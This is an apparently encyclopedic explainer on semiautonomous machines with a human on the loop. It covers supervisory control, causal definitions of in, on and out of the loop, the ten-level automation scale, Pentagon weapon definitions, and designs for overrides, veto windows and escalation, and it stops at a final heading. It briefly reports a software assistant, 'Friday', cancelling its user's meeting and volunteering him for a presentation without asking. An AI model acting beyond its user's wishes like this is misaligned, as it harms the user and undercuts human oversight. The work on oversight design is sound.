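# Semiautonomous machines with a human on the loop: definitions and control architectures

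## What does it mean for a human to be on the loop?

A machine has a human on the loop when it runs its normal operating cycle by itself while a person can watch it and step in. The "loop" is the control loop, the repeated cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the cycle cannot complete without a person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the cycle can complete without one, but a person can still stop it, change it or override the machine's decision with their own. With a human out of the loop, the machine is fully autonomous, so the cycle completes alone and nobody can affect it while it runs.

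Chemical plants, missile defences, driverless cars and software agents all use the on-the-loop arrangement. Machines that work this way are semiautonomous, meaning that they do their routine work alone but a person can intervene. The US Defense Department instead uses "semiautonomous" for weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, which are in-the-loop weapons.

### A storage tank, run three ways

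Take a water tank 4 metres deep with a floor area of 10 square metres. Users draw off 20 litres a second, and an inlet valve lets in 60 litres a second when open. A gauge sends the water level to a small controller, which opens the valve when the level falls to 2 metres and closes it when the level reaches 3 metres. This is a complete control loop, in which the controller reads the gauge, compares the reading with the two limits, moves the valve if necessary and reads the gauge again.

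With the valve open, the tank gains 40 litres a second, so the level rises 4 millimetres a second and takes 250 seconds to climb from 2 metres to 3. With the valve shut, the level drops 2 millimetres a second and takes 500 seconds to fall back. A full cycle takes twelve and a half minutes, so the valve moves about 230 times a day.

Suppose the owner wants a person to approve every movement. When the controller calculates that the valve should open, it puts a request on a screen and does nothing until an operator presses a button. The operator has to make 230 decisions a day, nearly all of them the same. If the operator walks away just as the level reaches 2 metres, the valve stays shut and the tank is dry in 1,000 seconds.

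If the approval step is removed, and the operator keeps the screen and gains a button that closes the valve, the tank goes on filling and draining even while the operator is at lunch. Suppose the gauge sticks at 2.5 metres while the valve is open. The controller never receives the reading that would make it close the valve, so the water keeps rising. It takes 250 seconds to rise from 3 metres to the rim, and an operator who notices in that time, perhaps from a second gauge or a camera, can press the button. If the operator doesn't notice, the tank overflows. Engineers use the term "default action" for what a machine does when the person does nothing. Under approval the default is to leave the valve where it is, whereas under supervision it is to carry on.

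In the final case, the controller is sealed in a box with no screen, remote link or hand valve. In normal operation, the tank behaves exactly as it did under supervision. The difference appears only when the gauge sticks, because nobody can close the valve. A reader therefore cannot tell from the log of an uneventful month whether the tank had a human on the loop or out of it.

### Included in principle, but not necessarily in practice

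The person on the loop, or supervisor, is often described as part of the design in principle but not necessarily in practice. To include them in principle, the tank's designer has to supply a display of the level and valve position, and a command channel from the button to the valve. The owner has to authorize the operator to close the valve without first phoning a manager. The operator needs enough training to know when the tank is working normally and what happens downstream when the water stops. The normal cycle uses none of this. The button may sit untouched for months, and the controller's rules don't refer to it. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of loop language in AI, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly write that "on the loop" usually means a human could intervene but does not have to.

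Someone who just happens to be nearby is not on the loop. A cleaner who passes the tank could in theory unplug the controller, but has no display, no authority and no idea what the level should be, and so would prevent an overflow only by luck.

Reading the records afterwards doesn't count either. An engineer who studies the level chart every Monday can change the limits for the coming week, but can't prevent the flood that happened last Thursday. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, in which instructions flow back to the machine, from keeping a colleague "in the loop", which only means keeping them informed. Even a person who watches in real time may only be informed in this sense. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes the NBS Mantis, a German gun system built to shoot down projectiles fired at military bases, whose automatic detection and firing "the operator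 only has to monitor". Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override, without which the operator is not on the loop.

### Supervisory control

Engineers were studying this arrangement, which they called supervisory control, well before the phrase "human on the loop" became popular. The term is closely associated with Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined machines with sensors and arms that people operate from a distance, focusing particularly on "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems".

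Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) quote Sheridan's best-known definition, from 1992, in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, a study of recommender systems. One or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", and the computer closes the control loop itself. The supervisor therefore receives information all the time but sends commands only now and then. Closing the loop means completing the path from measurement to action and back to measurement. The tank's operator sets the limits of 2 and 3 metres and watches the level, and the controller does the rest.

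The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop for the US National Research Council, compares the computer to subordinates who turn general directions into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results. The better the staff, the less the boss needs to be involved. The report also allows a looser use of the term, for a computer that only condenses data into a display or translates an operator's commands into detailed movements, with no feedback of its own. A human can be on the loop only in the strict sense of the term, because a computer without feedback cannot run the cycle alone.

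The strict sense does not require an advanced machine. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is an elevator operator, where the "computer" is a handful of relays. The doors close automatically, but when the operator sees a passenger about to step in, the operator presses the "door open" button to reverse them.

They break the supervisor's work into five steps, which the tank again makes concrete:

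- planning, or deciding how much water to hold in reserve;
- instructing the computer, by entering the two limits;
- monitoring the level and making small adjustments to the limits;
- intervening, by closing the valve when the gauge sticks;
- learning from the episode, perhaps by ordering a second gauge.

Monitoring and adjusting alternate at short intervals. New instructions follow an intervention after a longer interval, and lessons take longer still to shape new plans. Reading the logs is part of the learning step, so a supervisor may well do it too, but it cannot replace the ability to intervene.

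Sheridan and Hennessy hold that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because a person sets the goals. This complicates sorting machines by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, since the labels make sense only when the control cycle they describe is specified. For example, an undersea robot might accept an order to unscrew a nut, do so unaided, report back and wait for the next order. Its operator is on the loop for each turn of the robot's wrist but in the loop for the job as a whole, since no second task begins without a command.

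Writers use "in the loop" loosely. Rakova and Chowdhury discuss supervisory control as "human-in-the-loop" design, and Wilson and colleagues put the same label on one of Sheridan's diagrams. In such writing, "in the loop" can mean little more than "connected to the system somewhere", so the reader has to check whether the machine waits for the person.

### How the phrase spread

Military planners helped spread the phrase "on the loop" beyond engineering. The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists ten assumptions, one of which is that robust communications would make supervisory control possible. It explains "supervisory control" in brackets as "man on the loop". The Air Force also predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions" while keeping the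 ability to override the aircraft or change its level of autonomy in mid-mission. Deptula (2009), the general who presented the plan that July, repeated the explanation in his slides, *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*. The Air Force's use of "man on the loop" to explain "supervisory control" suggests that some readers already knew the phrase, so it may predate the plan.

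The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* superseded the plan in 2014, after less than five years. By then the phrase had entered the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012 by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted the Air Force's prediction and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons by the human involvement they need to select a target and use force: an in-the-loop weapon needs a human command, an on-the-loop weapon acts under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon acts with no human input. It presented this division as already in frequent use, but added that a weapon also counts as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

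Human Rights Watch (2013) found that its own term "human-on-the-loop weapon" corresponded to "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" in a 2012 US Defense Department directive. The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in the directive's sense and still have a human on the loop, so people who argue about "autonomous weapons" do not always mean the same machines.

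Wilson and colleagues object to the loop metaphor, at least outside robotics. In a tank or a robot arm, signals travel round a circuit and return to their starting point. In software that ranks patients for treatment, information comes in from many places and the decision does not normally flow back to them, so there may be no loop for anyone to be on. They are right that the metaphor can mislead, but the underlying distinction does not depend on it. One can still ask, as they do, whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or needs an instruction before it acts.

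### Why designers choose it

Speed is one reason to take the person out of the normal cycle. In a chapter on research needs for space in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan points out that a robot about to drop an object or hit an obstacle has to react sooner than a distant operator can. The Air Force listed reaction speed among the human limits that make unmanned aircraft attractive, and expected that by 2047 machines would go from observation to action in microseconds or nanoseconds. It also promised that people would be able to override them "instantaneously". At that pace, a supervisor could not stop a decision before the machine acted on it, and could at most stop later ones.

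Distance also delays control. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who steers a lunar machine by hand must make a small move, wait to see the result and then make another. Sheridan explains that feeding the forces on a remote arm back to the operator's hand makes this worse, because the delayed push destabilises the movement it is supposed to guide. Supervisory control gets round the delay by having a computer at the remote site close the loop and make the fast corrections, while the person sends goals, for which a few seconds rarely matter. A remote supervisor can also lose contact with the machine entirely. The Air Force conceded in its 2009 plan that no communication link is 100 percent guaranteed, and while the link is down the person on the loop can neither see what the machine is doing nor command it.

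Staffing is another consideration. Deptula's slides describe a harbour that went from four operators per crane to one operator for six cranes, a 24-fold reduction. In a similar estimate for drones, keeping 50 patrols in the air would take 570 pilots under the existing system, with ten for each patrol and 70 for aircraft in transit. Letting one pilot control up to four aircraft would reduce the total to 250. Automating half the patrols would reduce it to 150, including 25 pilots to monitor the 25 automated patrols. These were planning figures, not results, and they depend on one pilot monitoring an automated patrol being able to replace the ten needed for a conventional one.

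All three reasons favour removing the person, but a designer should keep one within reach for the cases the machine cannot handle. Sheridan observes that many tasks in space are too unpredictable for a programmed machine, or occur only once, so that building a special device for them would cost too much. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy judged people far better than computers at finding the best course in nonroutine circumstances in industrial processes. In the nuclear plants they describe, electronics trigger the main safety systems in an extreme emergency, while operators take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely. Computers have improved enormously since then, but part of the reason for that judgement is less dated: engineers often cannot specify in advance what a system should try to achieve in a situation nobody foresaw.

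Some designers want a human on the loop only temporarily. The Air Force expected trust in autonomous aircraft to grow step by step, and would let machines make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had settled the legal and ethical questions. A US planning document for ground robots, which Human Rights Watch quotes, gave "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one.

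## How does it differ from human-in-the-loop control and from full autonomy?

Computer scientists use "human in the loop" for people in very different positions. It can mean an annotator who repeatedly labels examples that a machine-learning system selects because its predictions for them are least certain, or a manager who could, in theory, override a program's recommendation on whom to hire. The system gets no more labels if the annotator goes home, whereas the program keeps running and its recommendations stand without the manager. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use this pair to show how muddled the vocabulary is, and propose sorting such cases by what the person causes.

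### A gate or a switch

Their definitions apply to a decision process, meaning any process that ends in an output, whether a score, a recommendation or a physical action. They call a run of the process "default" if nobody outside the process intervenes in it. In slightly simplified form, the definitions are:

- A person is in the loop if no run of the process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution.
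- A person is on the loop if every default run produces an effective output, but there is some possible run in which the person intervenes and prevents, changes or overrides that output, or changes the process itself.

Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, because nothing proceeds until the person acts. They compare the person on the loop to a switch, because the process runs on its own unless the person redirects it.

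Under these definitions, the person is in the loop if the machine waits when they do nothing. If the machine acts anyway, the person is on the loop if they could have stopped or changed the action before it took effect, and out of the loop otherwise.

In the water tank example described earlier, the operator who approved every valve movement was in the loop, because the valve could not move without approval. The operator with the stop button was on the loop, because the controller moved the valve without approval but the operator could stop it. Once the controller was sealed in its box, the system was fully autonomous, and nobody could close the valve.

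A supervisor who intervenes looks, in that moment, like a person in the loop. If an operator presses a button to close a valve that would otherwise have stayed open, the operator is necessary for that outcome. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish a person's role in one outcome from their role in the whole process. A person in the loop is necessary for every output, while a person on the loop is necessary only for the outputs they change. Watching a video of one emergency stop is therefore not enough to tell which kind of system the machine is.

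### Sign-offs, timers and silent watching

Suppose a clerk must sign every payment that a program prepares, and signs 500 a day without reading them. The clerk is still in the loop, because no payment takes effect until somebody signs it. Baum and Laux put the word "effectively" in their definition to cover this case, and count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". They don't think such a clerk provides useful oversight, but the test is whether the payment depends on a person's signature, regardless of how well that person judges it.

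A timer can make it harder to tell whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop. The tank's controller might display "Open valve?" with "yes" and "no" buttons and a 30-second countdown. If the controller cancels the movement when the countdown ends, the operator is in the loop. If it opens the valve, the operator is on the loop and the 30 seconds are a veto window, the time between a machine announcing an action and carrying it out. The display is the same in both cases, and the only difference is a software setting that the operator may never have seen. A company that adds "approve automatically after 24 hours" to its expenses system likewise moves its managers from in the loop to on the loop, even if their job descriptions don't change.

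Baum and Laux consider a supervisor who watches closely and deliberately does nothing. If the machine did not need the supervisor's consent, they argue, the watching made no difference to the actual output, but the supervisor would have stopped a faulty one. They regard this kind of vigilance as a large part of effective oversight.

On a literal reading of the causal definition, even a supervisor asleep at the console is on the loop, because they could still wake up and press the button. That definition sets a minimum. Baum and Laux, defining human oversight in the legal sense, also require preparation and the ability to monitor consciously.

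### Reviewing afterwards and setting limits beforehand

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control into three modes, according to when the person acts.

In the synchronous mode, the person watches in real time and can intervene immediately. For example, a safety operator might follow a fleet of warehouse robots through camera feeds and a dashboard. The robots navigate and pick items by themselves, and the operator steps in when something looks wrong.

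In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews the machine's work periodically, perhaps through daily logs or weekly audits. By then the decisions have taken effect, so the reviewer can only change the machine's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting a parameter or having it retrained.

In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the machine operates and does not watch it run. The limits might specify which actions the machine may take, or how much it may spend without permission.

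Control is synchronous rather than asynchronous if the person can intervene before the individual decision takes effect, however long the delay. Baum and Laux therefore count a batch of decisions "released only after batch review" as synchronous control with a delay. This example is hard to reconcile with their own rule about sign-offs, because if the batch cannot go out until someone has reviewed it, the reviewer belongs in the loop. The example fits on-the-loop control only if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

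Baum and Laux also describe a car in which one person occupies several positions at once. The car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the person is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic by itself, but the person can overrule the new route and is therefore on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, which rules out synchronous control. The person may still be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a legal range, which Baum and Laux count as anticipatory control.

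Calling such a person "on the loop" of the brakes arguably makes the term too broad. Every design decision limits what a machine will do later, so if setting limits in advance were enough, every programmer would be on the loop of every program they had written. The sealed tank would also have a human on the loop, because somebody chose its limits of 2 and 3 metres, and hardly any machine would count as fully autonomous.

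Baum and Laux anticipate this objection and set three conditions to separate anticipatory control from ordinary design. The person must act on a system that its provider has already put into service, set limits meant for a particular use of it, and be able to inspect how it behaves and revise those limits. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design. These conditions exclude the sealed tank if nobody ever opens the box, but include a tank whose owner unlocks the box every Monday to reset the limits.

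The conditions limit the category, but they don't show that everything in it should be called "on the loop". Baum and Laux say that only a synchronous supervisor can become necessary for an individual decision. They call anticipatory control a different kind of control, where the question is "is the space of permissible decisions adequately constrained?" They take it seriously because software agents may act too quickly, and in too many places, for anyone to watch, while limits set in advance would still apply. That is a good reason to set limits, but a weaker reason to describe them with a phrase that most people take to mean that somebody can step in. A passenger who hears that a human is on the loop of the brakes will expect that person to be able to release them. It is clearer to keep "on the loop" for synchronous control, which Baum and Laux call the classical case, and to call the other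 kinds review and advance limits.

### Where the ten-level scale changes in kind

Engineers had a finer instrument long before this debate. Sheridan and Verplank included a ten-level scale of automation in their 1978 report on undersea robots. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the shorter version that engineers now usually quote. In paraphrase, its levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
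2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to.
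10. The computer decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The scale presents these as ten steps of increasing machine authority, but Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 is different from those around it. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

If the tank's operator is away for a day, the controller at level 5 requests approval to move the valve, gets no answer and waits, so the valve doesn't move. At level 6, with a 30-second veto window before each movement, the valve moves about 195 times. That is fewer than the usual 230 because the tank's level drifts past each limit during the countdown, which makes every cycle longer. No other step on the scale changes the effect of the operator's absence as much as the step from level 5 to level 6. Between levels 2 and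 4, for example, the computer offers fewer options, but nothing happens until the person acts.

The upper boundary, between a human on the loop and a human out of the loop, is harder to find on the scale. For an instantaneous and irreversible action, such as setting off an explosive charge, the boundary is at level 7, where the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, when the person can no longer do anything about it.

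Many actions take longer. If the tank's controller wrongly opens the valve when the water is at 3 metres and then informs the operator, the operator still has 250 seconds to close it before the tank overflows. This is level 7, but the operator is on the loop for the overflow. Levels 7 to 9 rank machines by how much they report to the person, which doesn't determine whether the person can stop them.

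The boundary between human-on-the-loop control and full autonomy is therefore where the person loses the last chance to change the result, which does not correspond to a fixed number on the scale. A machine can also cross it while running. A drone whose operator can call off an attack has a human on the loop only until an enemy jams the radio link, even though the drone itself has not changed. Emergency braking in a car is also past the boundary because, although the controls work, the braking is over before the driver could use them.

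### Rival meanings of "semiautonomous"

The word "semiautonomous" is no help in drawing these lines, because soldiers and roboticists attach it to different machines.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines three types of weapon system in its glossary. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated", can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

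The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator" in its first definition. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the test is still whether a person has to act.

Under these definitions, a defensive gun that picks out and fires at incoming rockets is autonomous even when a soldier stands ready to stop it. An engineer might well call the same gun semiautonomous.

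The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a short guide for members of the US Congress, equates "semi-autonomous" with "human in the loop", "human-supervised" with "human on the loop", and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop" and "full autonomy". It also contrasts autonomous weapons with supervised ones, which is misleading because the directive's glossary expressly includes supervised weapons among the autonomous ones. Someone who has read only the primer would take "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that nobody can stop. The distinction matters in practice because the department's approval rules depend on the category.

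In robotics, the word "semi-autonomous" has more to do with a machine's abilities. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate autonomously under some conditions but may need human intervention to achieve its goals. For example, a Roomba vacuum can clean a floor alone but cannot climb stairs and sometimes gets stuck in a corner. Many machines that people call autonomous are semi-autonomous by this definition.

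For Zilberstein, a machine is semi-autonomous because it sometimes needs a person's help, but a machine can have a human on the loop without ever needing help. For example, a vacuum cleaner that needs no help is fully autonomous in that sense, but it still has a human on the loop if its owner is watching and can switch it off. "Full autonomy" can also mean that nobody can stop the machine, so an engineer who uses the term to mean that a machine needs no help may alarm people who misunderstand it.

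Zilberstein mentions another use of the term, for cars that monitor the driver and take over briefly to prevent an accident, for instance when the car drifts out of its lane. This reverses the usual roles, because the person drives by default and the machine intervenes.

#### Machines that halt and wait

Some machines operate on their own until they run into difficulty, then stop and wait for instructions. Zilberstein gives the example of NASA's Curiosity rover. When it detects certain irregularities, such as unusually high resistance in its wheels, it stops, reports to Earth and waits for engineers to assess the situation and make a new plan.

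Taken as a whole, such a machine's work falls between Baum and Laux's definitions. The engineers are not in the loop, because most of the rover's work goes ahead without them. They are not on the loop either, because that would require every default run to produce an output, and some runs end with the rover standing still. The definitions do fit if one treats routine driving and recovery from a fault as separate processes. The engineers are then in the loop for recovery, and they are on the loop for routine driving as long as a command can reach the rover in time to matter.

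The Department of Defense has a similar rule for its weapons. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. A weapon that is autonomous in normal use can therefore require an operator's input to continue in abnormal cases.

Zilberstein further sorts machines by whether they account for human help when they plan. A type I system plans as though it were the only actor. The ordinary Roomba is an example, since it may not model the possibility that someone could carry it upstairs. A type II system includes human actions in its plans, so a more advanced Roomba might text its owner asking to be carried to the second floor, then wait.

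A machine can become unsafe while it waits for a person to help. The approval-only tank, for example, ran dry in 1,000 seconds while waiting for its operator. Zilberstein calls a situation a "dead end" if the machine can no longer reach its goal even with human help, as when a rover has drained its battery and cannot recharge it. Otherwise the machine is in a "live state". Given an assumption about how people behave, including how late they may respond, a type II system is "strong" if it always stays in a safe state and "weak" otherwise.

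The table translates the terms. It uses "on the loop" in the narrow, synchronous sense.

| What happens if the person does nothing | Loop term | Baum and Laux | Ten-level scale | Department of Defense, for weapons | Zilberstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine waits every time | In the loop | Gate | 1 to 5 | Semi-autonomous, if it is waiting for a choice of target | No separate term |
| The machine acts, but the person could have stopped it | On the loop | Switch, synchronous | 6, and 7 to 9 while the person can still stop the action | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, if it never needs help |
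| The machine acts in routine cases and halts in difficult ones | On the loop for routine work, in the loop for the rest | A switch and a gate, for separate processes | Changes with the situation | No separate term | Semi-autonomous |
| The machine acts, and nobody could have stopped it | Out of the loop | Neither, unless someone reviews it or sets revisable limits | 10, and 7 to 9 once it is too late to stop the action | Autonomous, without operator supervision | Autonomous, if it never needs help |

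The military column may change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

### Which loop?

A critic can object that these labels are meaningless unless they refer to a specific decision. In Baum and Laux's car, a person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, but is in neither position when the car brakes in an emergency, so no single label describes the whole car.

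Whether a weapon has a human in the loop can depend on which stage of its operation is considered, so a manufacturer and a critic can describe the same weapon differently and both be right. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch. An operator selects the target, so a person is in the loop for selection. After launch the missile steers itself, and if no one can recall it, humans are out of the loop for the rest of the flight. The Pentagon's directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time its own shots, as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select targets.

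Even "selecting" a target is hard to define. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that the word was unclear: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The 2023 glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target or group of targets "for engagement". Under the same glossary, however, semi-autonomous weapons may identify "potential targets" by themselves. The distinction depends on when a potential target becomes an actual one, and a person who approves whatever the machine highlights may contribute little beyond final approval.

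Target selection can also shift from the person to the machine during a mission. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The glossary rules out the broadest reading, because it does not count a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, as a "specific target group", but it does not specify whether a group that has broken up still counts as one. If the drones must now work out which tanks to attack, much of the selection has passed from the commander to them, even though nobody has altered the drones or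 their orders.

The decision to strike may not take place in the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still read the directive as if it were about drones and missiles. Increasingly, they write, software combines the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and determines when to strike. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands drones. If we look only at the drone, a soldier who has to press "launch" may appear to be a human in the loop, even though software upstream has already chosen the target.

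The causal definition answers the objection by making every label relative to a process. A person is "in the loop" of a particular process with a particular output, and anyone can check this by asking what the process would produce if that person did nothing. The argument about the homing missile then becomes separate claims about choosing the target, timing the shot and steering, which can all be true. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens similarly proposed rating automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a machine can rank high at one stage and low at another.

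The definition does not say which process to examine, and Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on how one divides a system into processes. Someone could abuse this by defining the process too broadly. Somebody has to switch on every machine, so if the process starts with the switch, that person's contribution is necessary for every output, and even the sealed tank has a human in the loop. The Pentagon's definition prevents this with the words "once activated", which exclude the act of switching on. Someone could also define the process too narrowly. If it covers only the fraction of a second between the controller's command and the turning of the valve, nobody can intervene in any of the tanks, so every operator is out of the loop.

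It makes sense to set the start and end of the process according to the harm that the person is supposed to prevent. For the tank, that harm is an overflow, so the process should run from the gauge reading to the moment water reaches the rim. For the hiring program, it should run from the application to the point at which the employer can no longer reverse a rejection. A manager is on the loop if they can retrieve the application before then, but not if they learn of the rejection only after the job has gone to someone else.

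## How is a machine built so that a person can step in but need not?

The operator with the stop button could keep the water tank from overflowing because the water level reached a screen, the button reached the valve, and there was time to use both. Machines with a human on the loop generally have four parts:

- a fast inner loop, which the controller runs by itself;
- a slower outer loop, through which the person sets goals and limits;
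- a status channel, which reports what the machine is doing and what it will do next;
- a command channel, whose orders take priority over the controller's.

Designers combine these parts in several ways, which differ mainly in what the machine does while the person is silent and what prompts the person to act.

### Loops inside loops

Early aircraft autopilots held whatever pitch and roll the pilot chose. Later ones accepted a heading and an altitude and calculated the pitch and roll, and modern flight computers accept a route and calculate the headings. Each time, engineers added a control loop around the existing ones, and the pilot moved one loop outward. The innermost loop now corrects the aircraft many times a second, while the pilot may change the route once an hour. *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (2020) describes the same structure in hierarchical systems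 generally, where measurements travel upwards, each level sets goals for the level below, and the upper loops run much more slowly than the lower ones.

This difference in speed lets the person be absent, because the inner loop needs no new input as long as the last goal still makes sense. But it also means a mistake in the inner loop can start and finish between two of the supervisor's checks.

*Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gil, Albert and colleagues, 2019) lists the qualities that such a machine needs if people are to work with it. They include observability, which means that the user can perceive the machine's state, and controllability, which means that the user can cause or prevent particular actions. A status display that shows only the present state reveals a mistake only after it has begun. If the display also shows the next planned action, the supervisor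 can object beforehand. It should also show the age of the latest message, because a display that has stopped updating looks the same as one for a machine with nothing to report.

The operator's override has to bypass the controller and lock it out until the operator releases it. Suppose the tank's button closes the valve by sending a message to the controller. If the controller has crashed, the button does nothing. A direct wire from the button to the valve avoids that, but a controller that repeats its "open" command every second will reopen the valve at the next command.

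*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016 passed out in a tight turn and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The American instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student over the radio three times to recover, but had no way to control the F-16 except through the student, who was unconscious. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

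### Carrying on until someone intervenes

In the simplest arrangement, the machine works continuously and the supervisor can interrupt it at any moment. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) describes Salesforce software in which AI agents answer customers' messages. A supervisor can read the live transcripts, with flags for the customer's mood, and transfer any conversation to a human colleague. The software never requests a transfer and carries on unless the supervisor decides to intervene.

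The arrangement fails when the supervisor doesn't notice a problem. A supervisor's silence doesn't show that they are satisfied, since they may be busy or asleep. Noticing the problem isn't always enough, because someone who takes over a conversation at its twentieth message has to read the first nineteen while the customer waits, and may then contradict a promise the AI agent made earlier.

### Announcing an action and waiting

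A veto window, level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, gives the supervisor a prompt and some time to object. The original 1978 scale, which Gil and colleagues reproduce, has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The 2000 version specifies only a limited time, a weaker requirement that even a two-second window would meet.

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who studied cockpit automation, distinguished "management by exception", in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects, from "management by consent", in which it cannot act until the pilot agrees. A machine that runs continuously but can be overridden also works by exception, but it does not give warning before it acts or pause for objections.

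The choice between consent and exception depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm. Consent suits an action that is hard to undo and can wait, such as dumping fuel. Exception suits an action that is usually right and loses its value if delayed, such as a small detour around a storm.

A veto window fails if the supervisor is busy when the announcement arrives, or receives so many announcements that they stop reading them. It also fails if the announcement never arrives but the countdown runs anyway. A designer can prevent this last failure by starting the countdown only after the supervisor's screen confirms that it is displaying the announcement. The machine should also check conditions again before it acts, since they may change during the countdown.

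### Asking for help

With escalation, the machine must detect the difficulty, and the person only needs to respond. Wulf and colleagues describe a ServiceNow chatbot that scores its confidence in having understood a request. When the score falls below a threshold, typically about 60 percent, the chatbot passes the conversation and its full transcript to a human agent if one is available. A technician who enters error codes might deal only with the chatbot, but one who describes "a loud grinding noise" would probably reach a person.

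In this design, the machine by default acts on the cases it scores as easy and hands the others over to a person. Wulf and colleagues call this "human-in-the-loop" and reserve "human-on-the-loop" for supervisors who intervene on their own initiative. Under the causal definition, the person is in the loop only for the cases the machine hands over.

Escalation fails when the machine is wrong but its confidence score is high, because it sends no request to a person. Even if the chatbot's score were an accurate probability, a 60 percent threshold would let it act on some interpretations that had a 40 percent chance of being wrong. A higher threshold would catch more of these errors but give people more requests to answer.

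*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving requests for human input out of each software agent and into a separate component that all of a company's agents share. The component holds the rules on when to involve a person, which person, what kind of answer to seek, and whether to use a text message, email or dashboard. The company can then change a rule once for every agent and keep all the answers in one place. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the company may be able to automate them. That inference is weak where people approve without reading, because their approvals look the same in the record as considered ones.

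A machine can also learn when to ask a person before acting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an early attempt at the University of Southern California, where software assistants called Fridays rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group. Each Friday learned one set of rules for what its user would want and another for whether to act without asking. Initial tests went well. In daily use, one Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, and later volunteered the same user for a presentation he did not want to give. In both cases it had over-generalized from its training examples.

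In later research, semi-autonomous systems learn to adjust how much they do alone, as in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). For today's software agents, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent consider whether an action is reversible and whether anyone is available to answer when it decides whether to act, ask, seek authorization or hand back control. It adds that an agent should still respect the limits its user has chosen as its autonomy grows.

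### Setting limits and letting a monitor enforce them

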